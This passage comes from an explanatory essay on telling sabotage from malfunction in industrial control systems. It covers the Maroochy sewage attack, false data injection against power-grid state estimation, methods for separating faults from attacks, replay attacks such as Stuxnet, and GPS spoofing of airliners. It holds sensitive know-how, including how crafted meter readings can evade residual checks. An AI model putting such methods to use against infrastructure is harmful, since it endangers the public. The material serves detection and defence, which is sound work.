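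An independent measurement was also less useful here than at NORAD, where the satellites could show that there were no missiles. If a false instruction had switched off a pump, a technician who drove out to the station would find the pump off but could not tell who had stopped it. The visit could still expose a suppressed alarm, because the technician could see trouble that nobody at the control centre had heard about.

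### Why Yager renumbered station 14

At one point in the investigation, the messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. Yager went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He concluded that another computer of the same type as the station's was sending messages under the number 14, so he changed the real station's number to 3. After that, any message that carried the number 14 had to be false.

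The value of the change is easiest to see by asking what Yager should have found in his log under each explanation:

| Source of the bad messages | Number they carried before the change | Number they would carry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in the real station 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Another computer using the number 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A fault elsewhere that put the number 14 on messages | 14 | 14 |

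Until Yager renumbered station 14, the log would have looked the same under all three explanations, so watching the traffic for longer would not have shown him which was right. His inspection of the station made a defect there less likely but, as with NORAD's chip, could not rule out an intermittent one. After the renumbering, a defective station and an impostor would produce different logs. When the system malfunctioned again on 16 March, messages identified as coming from station 14 were still corrupting it, so the real station, which now had a different number, could not have been the source.

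Boden knew the system well and could make his messages look right, but he could not allow for a change that Yager had made without telling him. Yager therefore did not have to judge whether a message's contents were plausible, as a consistency check would have required. An investigator who plants a fact like this needs no outside source of the truth to catch false data, even when the data agrees with everything else on record.

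The test did not prove sabotage by itself. As the table shows, a fault elsewhere on the network could also have put the number 14 on messages. So could a spare computer that someone had left on in a workshop with its old number still set.

Later events on 16 March made these innocent explanations hard to believe. Yager exchanged messages over the network with the false station 14, then altered his own program to exclude its messages, which worked for a time. His computer was then briefly shut out of the network, and the intruder began to use the number 1. A forgotten spare computer might go on sending messages indefinitely, but it would be unlikely to change its number just after an engineer had blocked the old one. Idaho National Laboratory gives 16 March as the day the engineers confirmed that a person was causing the faults, though they did not yet know who.

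The trick worked only until the intruder switched to number 1. An intruder who discovers that a number no longer works can pick another that a real station is using, and the engineer has to start again. Abrams and Weiss recommend a more lasting arrangement in which the system authenticates each device before it accepts a connection. At Maroochy, a sender only had to state an identity. Even authentication might not have kept Boden out, since he had one of Hunter Watertech's own station computers, and a stolen device may carry valid credentials. Abrams and Weiss concede that an insider with his knowledge could have defeated the controls they propose.

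The utility spent more than $55,000 on new locks for every pumping station, according to Crawford, and it tightened control of keys and increased auditing. Locks protect the equipment inside a station, but they would not have stopped a radio message sent from a car.

### The spill and the arrest

The faults became more frequent and more serious even after the cause was known. The central computer could no longer control the network properly, so the council had to send workers out to operate pumps by hand. On 26 March, ten days after the engineers confirmed the attack, this workaround failed and a station overflowed.

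About 800,000 litres of untreated sewage escaped, roughly half an hour's flow for the whole network. It ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss give the same volume for the attacks as a whole and add that sewage reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a Hyatt Regency hotel. Crawford's report gives the volume as millions of gallons, but 800,000 litres is only about 211,000 US gallons. The smaller figure is probably better because both of the more detailed accounts use it. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, cleaning, monitoring and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000.

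Tripcony also said that the environmental authority had been trying to prosecute the utility, so the staff had to "let it slip" that they believed they were under attack. The authority had some reason to be cautious about this claim, because a utility that has spilled sewage would much rather blame an intruder than its own pumps. Until the engineers had evidence, an honest utility would have given the same explanation as an evasive one.

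Between about 7:30 and 9 p.m. on 23 April, someone using pumping station 4's number disabled the alarms at four stations. At about 10 p.m. police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop, a two-way radio tuned to the network's frequencies, and a station computer of the type used at Maroochy that was set to the number 4.

Accounts differ on how the police came to stop Boden. Abrams and Weiss say in their introduction that an officer happened to pull him over for a traffic violation. Later, where they follow the court's account closely, they say that he was already under suspicion and surveillance. Tripcony said that the utility had hired private investigators, who knew Boden's car and waited for it on bridges and overpasses along the route to Brisbane. He said they alerted the police, who chased Boden and ran him off the road. However, Tripcony put that night's intrusion at about 6:30 a.m.,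 which does not fit the evening times in the court's account. The chance traffic stop is the least likely version, because people were watching for Boden in both the court's account and Tripcony's. The details of the chase are harder to trust, since Tripcony was telling the story to an audience years later.

How much credit the diagnosis deserves depends on whether an officer stopped Boden by luck or he was already under surveillance. Surveillance would mean somebody had already narrowed the search, whereas with a lucky stop, the engineers had proved an attack but might never have found the attacker. Yager and others testified that the intruder knew the system in more detail than even the council's technical staff were likely to, which suggested someone who had worked for the contractor.

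Nobody had seen Boden send a message, so the case against him depended on comparing records. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attack times Yager had logged, and Tripcony said that the last messages on it exactly matched the utility's recordings of the radio traffic. A police computer expert, Sergeant Kingsley, found that someone had used Hunter Watertech's configuration program on the laptop at least 31 times between 7 and 19 April. The program last ran at 9:31 p.m. on 23 April, about half an hour before the police stopped the car. There was evidence that its only practical use was to work with the sewage system.

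Serial numbers linked the radio and the station computer to Hunter Watertech. Boden told the police that everything in the car was his and that he used the laptop for study, personal letters and his family's business. He later wrote to ask for it all back. Without Yager's log, the prosecution could still have shown that he had suspicious equipment and had run the program, but it would have had no record of the attacks to compare with the laptop's usage record.

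### When the sabotage began

The sources give different dates for the start of the attack. Crawford says it began in January 2000, and Idaho National Laboratory dates the first faults to late January. The offences in the criminal case ran from 9 February, but the computer intrusions for which the jury convicted Boden began on or about 28 February. Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April. A press report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News places the 46 attempts in March and April.

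Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Staff noticed faults in January, before anyone was logging messages. The laptop's useful evidence starts later than the log, because someone reloaded most of the laptop's software on 28 February and installed the program for reaching the sewage system the next day. Investigators therefore had neither record for January, only the log for most of February, and both after that.

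Boden may well have caused the January faults too. They began in the month when the council rejected him, and they resembled the later ones. But a new system was also most likely to have real installation errors in those first weeks, and no surviving record distinguishes the two causes. Yager's program could not recover messages sent before he started it.

### Sabotage or malfunction in court

At his trial, Boden argued that some of the messages behind the charges could have come from a malfunction or mistakes by council employees. His best evidence was three sets of identical messages sent on the same day from addresses 000, 099 and 004, the identifying numbers that the messages carried. The prosecution claimed that only those from 004 were his. Boden said that if something other than an intruder had produced the others, it could have produced those from 004 as well.

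This was a sensible argument about what distinguished the messages that the prosecution blamed on Boden from identical ones that it did not. The address alone could not distinguish them, since the whole case against him rested on a sender being able to choose any address.

Lewer, an engineer who had worked on the installation for Hunter Watertech, replied that all three messages had come from the program that staff used to configure the station computers. He thought that people trying to repair the effects of the intrusion had sent those from 000 and 099, and that these were doing no damage. Yager, who gave evidence some days later, said that such messages had appeared over several days and were the work of maintenance staff, either Hunter Watertech's own or council employees under its direction. He ruled out mechanical error and said that a different person had definitely sent the messages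 from 004.

If the engineers were right, Boden's comparison failed because people had produced all three sets of messages. The repair staff and the intruder were using the same program, so their messages could easily look alike. A repair and an act of sabotage may even involve identical instructions, because the effect of an instruction depends on the circumstances. An order to stop a pump can cause a flood if the pump ought to be running, but is harmless otherwise.

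The jury could fairly have counted the engineers' ties to Hunter Watertech as a weakness in their evidence. Yager worked for the company and Lewer used to, and it would have been to blame if its new system had been malfunctioning. Yager also had more time than Lewer to think about the awkward messages, which could have made his explanation more accurate or merely more complete. The laptop was stronger evidence because Boden had kept it himself, and nobody challenged Sergeant Kingsley's evidence about how often its owner had run the program.

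The repair work had made the log harder to interpret. Each time Boden changed the settings, staff sent messages to correct them, and the log recorded both sets of messages. If every technician had written down what he sent and when, the lawyers could have ruled out those messages and argued only about the rest. Instead, the court had to rely on engineers to work out afterwards who had probably sent each message.

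Leftover faults caused similar confusion after the arrest. Abrams and Weiss say that the problems associated with the attack stopped once the police had Boden, which is good evidence that he was responsible. But Idaho National Laboratory says that the total number of faults did not return to normal until October, because the problems had compounded. Both statements can be true, since the false messages stopped in April but the harm they had done took months to put right. The count of false messages was a better test than the daily count of faults, which in May might have led someone to think that the police had arrested the wrong man or that the system had always been defective.

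The network also had faults that Boden did not cause, as it had before January. According to Abrams and Weiss, these mattered little once the evidence had shown that a person was behind the malfunctions in question. That is a fair answer to whether there was any sabotage, but it is less satisfactory for deciding what caused a particular message or stopped pump, because ordinary faults can happen on the same day as sabotage.

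The jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts: 27 of using a restricted computer without consent, two of stealing, and one of causing serious environmental harm. On 31 October 2001 the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss say that his appeal failed, but the case history published by Queensland Judgments shows that it succeeded in part. In *R v Boden*, decided on 10 May 2002, the Court of Appeal considered whether the evidence had entitled the jury to reach its verdicts. It set aside six convictions (counts 21 to 26) and refused him leave to appeal against his sentence. In June 2003 the High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal, which raised only questions of fact.

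Twenty-four convictions therefore stood. The appeal was about whether the evidence supported the verdicts, so the court presumably overturned the other six because the evidence for them was insufficient, even though it accepted that Boden had attacked the network on other occasions.

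## Power grids: false measurements that pass the consistency check

The control centre of an electric power grid receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters, some of which may be wrong at any time. Software compares the readings with one another and discards those that do not fit. In Asimov's story, Mackenzie relied on the same kind of consistency check to keep false data out of the Machine. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that an attacker who knows the layout of a grid can falsify its readings by any amount without changing the result of the check. Other researchers later worked out how to make the check discard readings from accurate meters, so that engineers would blame working equipment.

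Boden's attack on the Maroochy sewage network caused a flood and left a log of radio messages, but the research on power grids consists almost entirely of proofs and simulations. These establish what an attacker could do with certain knowledge and access, but not how easily anyone could get them.

### How a control centre checks its meters

Meters on a grid record the power flowing along each line and the power entering or leaving the network at each *bus*, a junction where lines meet. Operators also need to know the voltage angle at each bus, which is the timing of its alternating voltage relative to the other buses. They can calculate every flow in the network from the full set of angles. They use the results to decide, for example, whether to raise the output of one power station in case another breaks down.

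Software works out the angles from the readings, which is called *state estimation*. Its simplified form uses the equation z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the network (the list of angles), and e is the list of random meter errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Multiplying H by a state gives the readings that perfect meters would show in that state.

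A grid has more meters than unknowns, so usually no state fits every reading exactly. The software's best estimate, x̂, is the state that minimizes the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted readings, with more weight on the more accurate meters. The *residual*, z − Hx̂, is the actual readings minus the readings that x̂ predicts.

If the squared residuals add up to more than a threshold, the software treats some of the data as bad. It removes the reading whose residual is largest relative to how much that meter's residual normally varies. It then makes a new estimate and repeats the process until the data pass.

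Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same 10-megawatt flow. The best estimate is the average of their readings. If one meter reads 16 and the other two read 10, the estimate is 12 and the residuals are 4, −2 and −2, whose squares add up to 24. If each meter's random error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, working meters would produce a total above 6 only about one time in twenty, so 24 sets off the alarm. The software removes the meter that reads 16, and the estimate returns to 10.

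A smaller error would pass the check. If one meter read 12, the squared residuals would add up to only 2.7, and the estimate would be wrong by two-thirds of a megawatt. Mackenzie could fairly call an error of that size too small to matter. But if all three meters read 16, the estimate is 16 and every residual is zero. The residuals would also be zero if all three read 160, because the check measures only how far the readings disagree with one another.

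### A large falsification with no effect on the residual

Anyone who controls every meter can obviously deceive the control centre. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved something less obvious, which is that an attacker can do it with only some of the meters. Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the true readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

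(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂.

This is the residual the true readings would have given. The false amounts are exactly the changes that accurate meters would have shown if the state of the grid had changed by c, so they add no inconsistency for the software to detect. The proof holds for c of any size. The attacker does not need to see the true readings, because a depends only on H and the error the attacker wants to cause.

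For example, suppose that a town, B, is at the end of a single line from a substation, A. The town uses 50 megawatts, all of which A receives from the rest of the grid and passes on. An attacker wants the control centre to believe that the town is using 70:

| Meter | True reading (MW) | False reading (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Power generated at A, less power used there | 0 | 20 |
| Power entering the line at A | 50 | 70 |
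| Power leaving the line at B | 50 | 70 |
| Power used in the town | 50 | 70 |

The control centre's readings now show A generating, the line carrying and the town using 20 megawatts that don't exist. The readings still show the power entering each place as equal to the power leaving it. If the attacker had falsified only the last meter, its reading would not have matched the other three.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested the attack on five standard simulation networks, ranging from 9 to 300 buses. In the longer journal version of *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, they reported that an attacker free to choose the meters needed to falsify only four in each network. The example above also requires four, as one would expect wherever a bus connects to the grid by a single line. The largest network had 1,122 meters, and the computer took about a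 tenth of a second to work out which four to falsify and how.

Causing a particular error at a particular bus was harder. In the 300-bus network, the attacker usually had to compromise about ten meters and never more than 27. Doing this without changing the estimates for any other bus took fewer than 40 meters. Causing chosen errors at ten buses at once took up to 140.

An attacker who could tamper only with the meters within reach would do much worse. With a random 30 percent of the meters, Liu and colleagues found a workable attack about 60 percent of the time in the 300-bus network but only about 10 percent of the time in the 118-bus network. Success became almost certain at about 40 percent of the meters in the larger network and 60 percent in the smaller. An attacker who cannot choose which meters to tamper with would therefore need several hundred, rather than a few, to be almost certain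 of success.

These results show that self-consistent false data on a grid can be grossly wrong, and that an ordinary desktop computer can construct them. This contradicts Mackenzie's claim that such data would have to be subtly wrong and too difficult for humans to construct.

Part of his argument still holds, because the Machine also used past data, whereas the grid's residual check uses only current readings. If the town had never used more than 55 megawatts, a reading of 70 would look odd to anyone who knew that, and a reading of 500 would look absurd. Liu and colleagues accept that experienced operators might notice such readings. The attacker therefore has to keep the false figures plausible, but a false 70 on a hot evening, when the town might really use that much, could still mislead operators about the load on the line.

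### Whether anyone could do it

The attacker needs to know H, and H changes whenever engineers take a line out of service for maintenance or equipment fails. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to alter readings, either at meters in guarded substations or on their way to the software that uses them.

In 2009 the researchers warned of possible "catastrophic impacts" and wrote that it would be wrong to assume that nobody could obtain the information needed for an attack. But in 2011 they concluded that practical constraints strictly limited such attacks, which did "not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They also pointed out that the equation z = Hx + e simplifies how large grids behave, so false readings calculated from it might have less effect on a control centre that uses the full nonlinear equations.

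A simulation has since weakened this last doubt. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013), in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation*, calculated false readings of a related kind from the simplified equation and fed them to a simulated control centre that used the full equations. The readings still moved its estimate as intended. But they too assumed an attacker who knew the properties of the lines and could alter the chosen meters, so the simulation does not resolve the problem of access.

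Access is easiest for an insider, as Boden was at Maroochy. The number of meters may also matter less than the simulations suggest, because one computer stores all the readings. Someone who broke into it could alter 140 readings as easily as four, without visiting a substation, and might well find the current H on the same premises.

### Making honest meters look faulty

Kim and colleagues designed an attack that, unlike those described so far, sets off the alarm so that the software will remove the wrong meters.

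In the example with three meters, suppose the attacker controls two and makes both read 16, while the third correctly reads 10. The estimate is 14 and the residuals are 2, 2 and −4. The correct meter now has the largest residual, so the software discards it. The two remaining meters agree, the new estimate is 16, and the data pass the consistency check. To anyone who reads the record afterwards, it will look as if a meter failed and the software dealt with it correctly.

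The attacker chooses a group of meters whose loss would leave the control centre without enough measurements to determine the state of the grid. An attacker who controls the whole group can falsify the state without causing an alarm, and Kim and his co-authors cite an earlier proof that controlling only part of it is not enough to do this. Their own attack needs only about half the group, because it can make the software discard the other half. In the 14-bus test network, for instance, one such group consists of the seven meters around bus 3, so three or four might be enough. All 408 groups they examined in two networks met the mathematical condition for the attack to work when the meters' random errors are small.

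This attack matters for diagnosis because it produces false evidence of a malfunction. Engineers designed the check to find broken meters, so when it flags one, they have good reason to send a technician to replace it. If the technician tests the old meter and finds it accurate, that should raise suspicion about the meters whose readings conflicted with it. An independent measurement from a portable instrument at the same spot would show which meters were wrong.

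Detecting false measurements would not show why they were wrong. Liu and colleagues note that engineers had long known that related errors in several bad meters can give a good meter the largest residual, even without an attacker. Two meters that depend on the same badly calibrated component could make an accurate third meter look faulty, just as two hacked meters could.

### Whether an anomaly can show its own cause

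An operator who sees a large residual knows only that the measurements do not fit the model. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, treat attacks as "induced faults" and use the same alarm for both. That is sensible for detecting a problem, but engineers still have to work out the cause.

In *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, Roy and Dey (2023) tried to determine from the anomaly itself whether a physical fault or a cyberattack caused it. They considered machinery that a computer controls over a network, such as a chemical plant or a set of pumps. Their attacker falsifies the commands sent to the machinery but leaves the readings alone. Software compares the real plant with a mathematical model running alongside it and estimates what unknown disturbance would explain the difference.

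The method depends on the direction of this disturbance. An attacker who acts through the commands can push the plant only in the directions that commands can, which are listed in a table called B. A fault pushes it in directions that depend on which part has failed. Engineers list those in a second table, E, by working out how each part might fail and what would follow. Roy and Dey calculate the distance from the estimated disturbance to the nearest one an attack could cause, then subtract the distance to the nearest one a fault could cause. A positive result indicates a fault, and a negative result indicates an attack.

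The simulated plant has two measured quantities. An attack of size 1 changes their rates by B = (3, 2), and a fault of size 1 changes them by E = (2, 5). These directions form two lines through the origin, about 35 degrees apart. A fault of size 5 gives a disturbance of (10, 25), which lies on the fault line and 15.3 units from the attack line, so the metric is about +15.3. An attack of size 1 gives (3, 2), which lies on the attack line and 2.0 units from the fault line, so the metric is about −2.0.

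The first figure is larger only because the disturbance is larger, and an attack of size 7.5 would give −15.3. The metric had the right sign in both of Roy and Dey's simulations, one of a fault and one of an attack. But it was not yet positive during the first fifth of a second of the fault, because the software was still estimating the disturbance. A control system that reacted instantly might have mistaken a worn part for an attack.

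A more serious limit is that no further calculation can separate an attack from a fault when both produce the same disturbance. Such a disturbance lies on both lines, so both distances are zero and the metric is zero. This cannot happen in the simulated plant, because the lines cross only where there is no disturbance, but it is common in practice. A burnt-out pump, for example, affects the flow in the same way as a pump stopped by a false command, as at Maroochy.

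The problem gets worse as the attacker gains control of more equipment. If the simulated plant had a second set of commands that pushed it in a different direction, an attacker who controlled both sets could produce any disturbance. The distance to the nearest possible attack would then always be zero, so the metric could never be positive and could never identify a fault.

Roy and Dey also give a formula for an attack that mimics a fault, α = B†Ef, where f is the size of the fault, α is the size of the attack, and B† is the pseudoinverse of B. The mimicry works only if Bα equals Ef exactly, which means the disturbance lies on both lines. When no exact solution exists, the pseudoinverse still gives the nearest one. For the fault of size 5, the formula gives an attack of about 6.2, which produces a disturbance of (18.5, 12.3) instead of (10, 25). The metric for that disturbance is about −12.6,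 so it clearly counts as an attack.

The method also assumes that a fault and an attack never happen together. If the simulated plant had a fault of size 1 and an attack of size 1 at once, the disturbance would be (5, 7) and the metric about +1.0. The operators would repair the fault and have no reason to look for the attacker. This is a strong assumption, since both Maroochy and Multivac had several causes at once. A fault left out of E could also lie closer to the attack line.

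*Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to separate faults from attacks even when both are present. The method runs two copies of the estimating software, one at the plant and one at the control centre. The plant's copy uses the commands the plant receives and the readings it sends, while the control centre's copy uses the commands the centre sends and the readings it receives.

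If a pump burns out, both copies receive the same commands and readings, so their estimates agree, but the estimates differ if somebody changes a message in transit. The comparison therefore depends on where the error entered, which is better evidence of tampering than the error's effect on the plant. It works only if the computers at both ends are uncompromised and at least some of the channels between them are free of the attacker. An accidental fault in the communications equipment, like the failed chip at NORAD, could also make the estimates differ.

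### Recorded readings and the secret test signal

Roy and Dey's remaining assumption is that the sensor readings are accurate. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, had already shown that an attacker can falsify them. At Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, it recorded readings during normal operation, then replayed them to the operators while it made the centrifuges run in ways that damaged them.

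A recording of this kind passes any test of whether the readings agree with one another, because they agreed when the sensors took them. Software like Roy and Dey's would compare the recording with its model and estimate a disturbance close to zero, leaving nothing to classify. The plant's staff would find broken machines but see normal readings on their screens, which most engineers would take as a sign of bad parts.

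Operators can make small changes that an attacker cannot predict, then look for their effects in the readings. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) describes an earlier result that a signal unknown to the attacker can expose a replayed recording. This is a kind of known-answer test, and like Yager's renumbering of station 14 at Maroochy, it works because the attacker does not know what the operators changed.

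Suppose the operators nudge the speed of a pump up, down, down and up, in an order they chose at random, and each nudge changes the flow by 2 litres a second. Live readings should change by +2, −2, −2 and +2. A recording contains the effects of the nudges made on the day it was recorded, perhaps +2, +2, −2 and −2. The software multiplies each change in flow by +1 if today's nudge was up, or by −1 if it was down, and adds up the results. The live readings give 8 and the recording gives 0. Real readings are noisy, so the operators would need a much longer sequence, with nudges large enough to detect but too small to upset the plant.

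The test catches an attacker who plays back old data, but a better-informed attacker can pass it by altering live data. Someone who has slowed the pump enough to cut the flow by 30 litres a second could add 30 to each live reading. The altered readings would still show the effects of the operators' nudges. Pasqualetti and his co-authors proved, for the systems they studied, that if an attacker knows everything about the plant, adding a test signal detects nothing that careful monitoring over time would miss without one.

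The nudges can also be missing from the readings because the pump has jammed at one speed or the flow meter has stuck. Taheri and colleagues warn that a related method, which regularly alters the control signal, can mistake a fault for an attack in the same way. The operators would have to send someone to check the pump and the meter. If the pump's speed is responding to the nudges and the meter works when tested on the spot, something between the meter and the control room is replacing the readings.

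Kim and colleagues mention a proposal for a similar test on the power grid, in which operators deliberately alter the electrical properties of some lines and check whether the readings respond as they should. The alteration changes H, so an attacker still using the old H will usually produce false readings that no longer fit. But the test would not protect the town at the end of the single line, because changing that line's properties alters all the relevant entries in H in the same proportion, and the attacker's four false amounts would still agree with one another.

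### Protecting some sensors and comparing the rest

Operators can use the proof to choose which meters to protect, just as attackers can use it to choose which to falsify. An attacker cannot hide a falsification if the meters beyond their reach are enough by themselves to determine the state of the grid. An operator can therefore concentrate locks, guards and secure communications on such a set of meters and leave the others less well protected.

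In the example with three meters, protecting one is enough to prevent a hidden attack. An attacker can still set the other two to 16, and the software will then discard the protected meter, which reads 10. The operators would need to set the software to trust that meter over the others. But they cannot trust it completely because, as Kim and his co-authors point out, a meter protected from tampering can still break down. If a protected meter disagrees with two unprotected ones, either it has failed or their readings are false, and someone has to go and check.

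The protection also has to cover what the sensor measures. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, give the example of an attacker who puts a heater beside a temperature sensor. The sensor works correctly and reports the temperature around it accurately, but the reading is false as a measure of the whole room's temperature. Encrypting the sensor's messages would not prevent this.

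Chattopadhyay and Mitra consider it too restrictive to assume that some of an operator's sensors are certain to be safe. Their software instead makes separate estimates from different groups of sensors and raises the alarm when the estimates differ too much. In simulations with few false alarms, it was up to 75 percent more likely to detect an attack than an earlier method that relied on safe sensors. Chattopadhyay and Mitra still have to assume a maximum number of sensors that the attacker can control at once. If the attacker controls them all, the estimates can agree and still be false, as the three meters' readings were when they all showed 16.

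They tested their method against an attack that exploits checks that measure only the size of an error. The software predicts each reading and uses the difference between prediction and reading to correct its estimate. If the true reading is 3 above the prediction, the attacker reports one that is 3 below. The square of the difference is 9 either way, so the false reading passes the check, but the software corrects its estimate in the wrong direction every time.

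Monitoring over time gives operators another chance to catch false readings. Pasqualetti and his co-authors proved that a check that looks at each moment separately cannot detect an attack on the physical behaviour of a system, whereas one that uses a model of how the system should change over time misses only a narrow class of attacks, in which the attacker chooses the interference so that its effects never appear in the readings. The researchers designed one such attack that would steal water from the reservoir of a simulated municipal network. These attacks are much harder to carry out than attacks that only have to pass the residual check.

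Checking errors over time can also detect falsifications that are too small to notice in a single reading. Murguia and Ruths studied the CUSUM, or "cumulative sum", check, which adds up excess error across readings. Suppose a sound sensor's squared error averages 1, and the software subtracts 1.5 from each squared error before adding it to a total that cannot fall below zero. The total for a sound sensor will usually stay low. If an attacker adds a steady falsification that raises the average to 2, most individual readings will still look normal, but the total will grow by about 0.5 per reading and reach an alarm threshold of 20 after about 40 readings. An attacker who knows these settings can still keep the falsification small enough to avoid an alarm, and Murguia and Ruths calculate how much harm such an attacker can do.

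More recent work tries to guarantee a limit on how often such alarms are wrong. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each new reading with a weighted average of the latest ones, because a true reading should stay close to it. Their software does not need to know the attacker's strategy in advance. They proved a limit on the false alarm rate when the attacker acts only occasionally, and showed that the software will rarely miss an attack above a certain strength. In simulations it performed about as well as a CUSUM test optimised for a particular kind of attack.

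The guarantee against missed attacks does not cover weaker ones, so a patient attacker could still use small falsifications. Das and his co-authors also suggest that the same approach might detect ordinary faults quickly. That would make it more useful to a plant's operators, but they would not know from an alarm whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

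## False satellite positions and terrain warnings in airliners

Research on power grids deals mostly with simulated attacks, but airliners have been receiving false data in flight since September 2023. Military transmitters near conflict zones broadcast imitation satellite signals that give an airliner's receiver the wrong position, altitude and time. The false data can trigger a recorded order to pull up when there is no mountain ahead, even though the warning system has no fault.

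Pilots have seconds to respond, whereas NORAD's officers had minutes. False warnings have also become so common that some crews hesitate or switch the system off, which could be fatal if a warning is real.

### How the terrain warning works

Terrain warnings are meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, usually when cloud or darkness hides it. The system has a basic part and an enhanced part, and only the enhanced part depends on satellites, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP is an association of people who work in international flight operations, and 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, manufacturers and other specialists took part in its study.

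The basic ground proximity warning system, or GPWS, uses a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground to measure the aircraft's height above it. The system warns the crew if, for example, that height is shrinking too fast. Spoofed satellite positions do not affect the system, but its altimeter points downwards and cannot detect a cliff ahead, so the warning may come late.

Enhanced GPWS (EGPWS) checks for hazards ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. It takes the position from the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American network of navigation satellites. If the aircraft seems likely to hit something, the system issues a "pull up" warning. Airlines train pilots to respond at once by climbing as steeply as they can.

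The system also uses GPS to calculate altitude, which explains how it can warn of mountains while an airliner is cruising. A false horizontal position alone could not cause such a warning, because an airliner at 36,000 feet is higher than any mountain. Near an airport, a smaller altitude error is enough. If an aircraft is 4,000 feet above flat ground and the system puts it 3,800 feet too low, the map will show the ground only 200 feet below.

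### What happens on a spoofed flight

GPS satellites transmit at about 50 watts from 20,000 kilometres away, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. A typical encounter begins with jamming, in which the transmitter sends out noise and the receiver loses the satellites. Imitation signals follow, and the receiver accepts them.

The position then jumps, typically by 60 to more than 200 nautical miles. A receiver could reject such a jump by comparing the new position with the last one, but after jamming it is searching for satellites again and has no recent position to compare. Mackenzie's consistency check also relied on past data.

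At least 16 aircraft systems use GPS, so the false data spread quickly. The cockpit clock may change to another date, and ground computers may then reject the aircraft's text messages as too old or dated in the future. On the pilots' map, the aircraft may appear far from its route. The autopilot sometimes turns the aircraft to follow the false position. In September 2023, one aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base.

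Terrain warnings may start in the spoofing area or hours later. The GPS receiver can recover while the terrain system still holds some of the false position and altitude, so the alarm can go off as the aircraft descends towards its destination. Some crews have heard it until landing.

The receiver can also fail again after seeming to recover. Each satellite broadcasts data about its own orbit, which the receiver stores until they expire. In a worst case described by OPSGROUP, the spoofer sends false orbital data for satellites that are still below the horizon, with a time label a few hours ahead. When the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver uses the real satellites overhead and gives the correct position. An hour or more later, the other satellites rise, and the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits in its memory. It can ignore one bad satellite, but eventually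 it has false data for most of those in view.

This may have happened to United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed early in the flight, and its recorded track was jagged all the way to America. OPSGROUP argues that a drifting inertial system would have produced a smooth error, but it presents the stored orbits as a plausible but unproven explanation.

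### How common spoofing is, and its real targets

OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. It also counted 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August, or about 1,300 a day. The Wall Street Journal (2024), using analyses from the same Swiss researchers, reported a rise from a few dozen a day in February to more than 1,100 in August. The two sources' figures for early 2024 differ, but both exceed 1,000 a day by August.

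Newer figures are harder to compare because they count different things. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, collects data recorded on board aircraft. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of GPS signal per thousand flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Jamming can cause these losses without any spoofing, and IATA was still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

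IATA's incident reports point to a steeper rise, with spoofing incidents 193 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023 and jamming incidents 67 percent higher, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. The spoofing figure may not mean that spoofing became more frequent after 2023, because the wave that OPSGROUP describes began only in September of that year. If incidents had continued at a constant rate from then on, a full year would have had three times as many as the last four months of 2023, an increase of 200 percent.

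Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) reported in April that GPS interference was affecting around 900 flights a day. Although this figure also includes jamming, it is lower than OPSGROUP's for August 2024, so the number of affected flights may not have kept growing. In July, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency nevertheless found in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) that interference had become more intense and sophisticated, with more severe effects.

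Almost none of these false signals are aimed at airliners. Military units send them mainly to mislead drones and missiles, and civil aircraft pick them up too. OPSGROUP found no direct attacks on civilian aircraft. CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations, also says in its guide *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) that nobody is directly targeting civil operators.

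An airliner's apparent malfunction is therefore usually a side effect of an attack on something else. The false data are deliberate but not meant to sabotage the airliner. An investigator who asks who would gain from making the airline's equipment look faulty will probably find nobody, and may wrongly conclude that the equipment is broken.

### How to tell spoofing from a faulty receiver

EASA says that no specific cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Pilots may see only that GPS has failed, as they would if the receiver had broken. According to Garmin's manual *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a spoofer who only partially captures a receiver also produces effects much like jamming.

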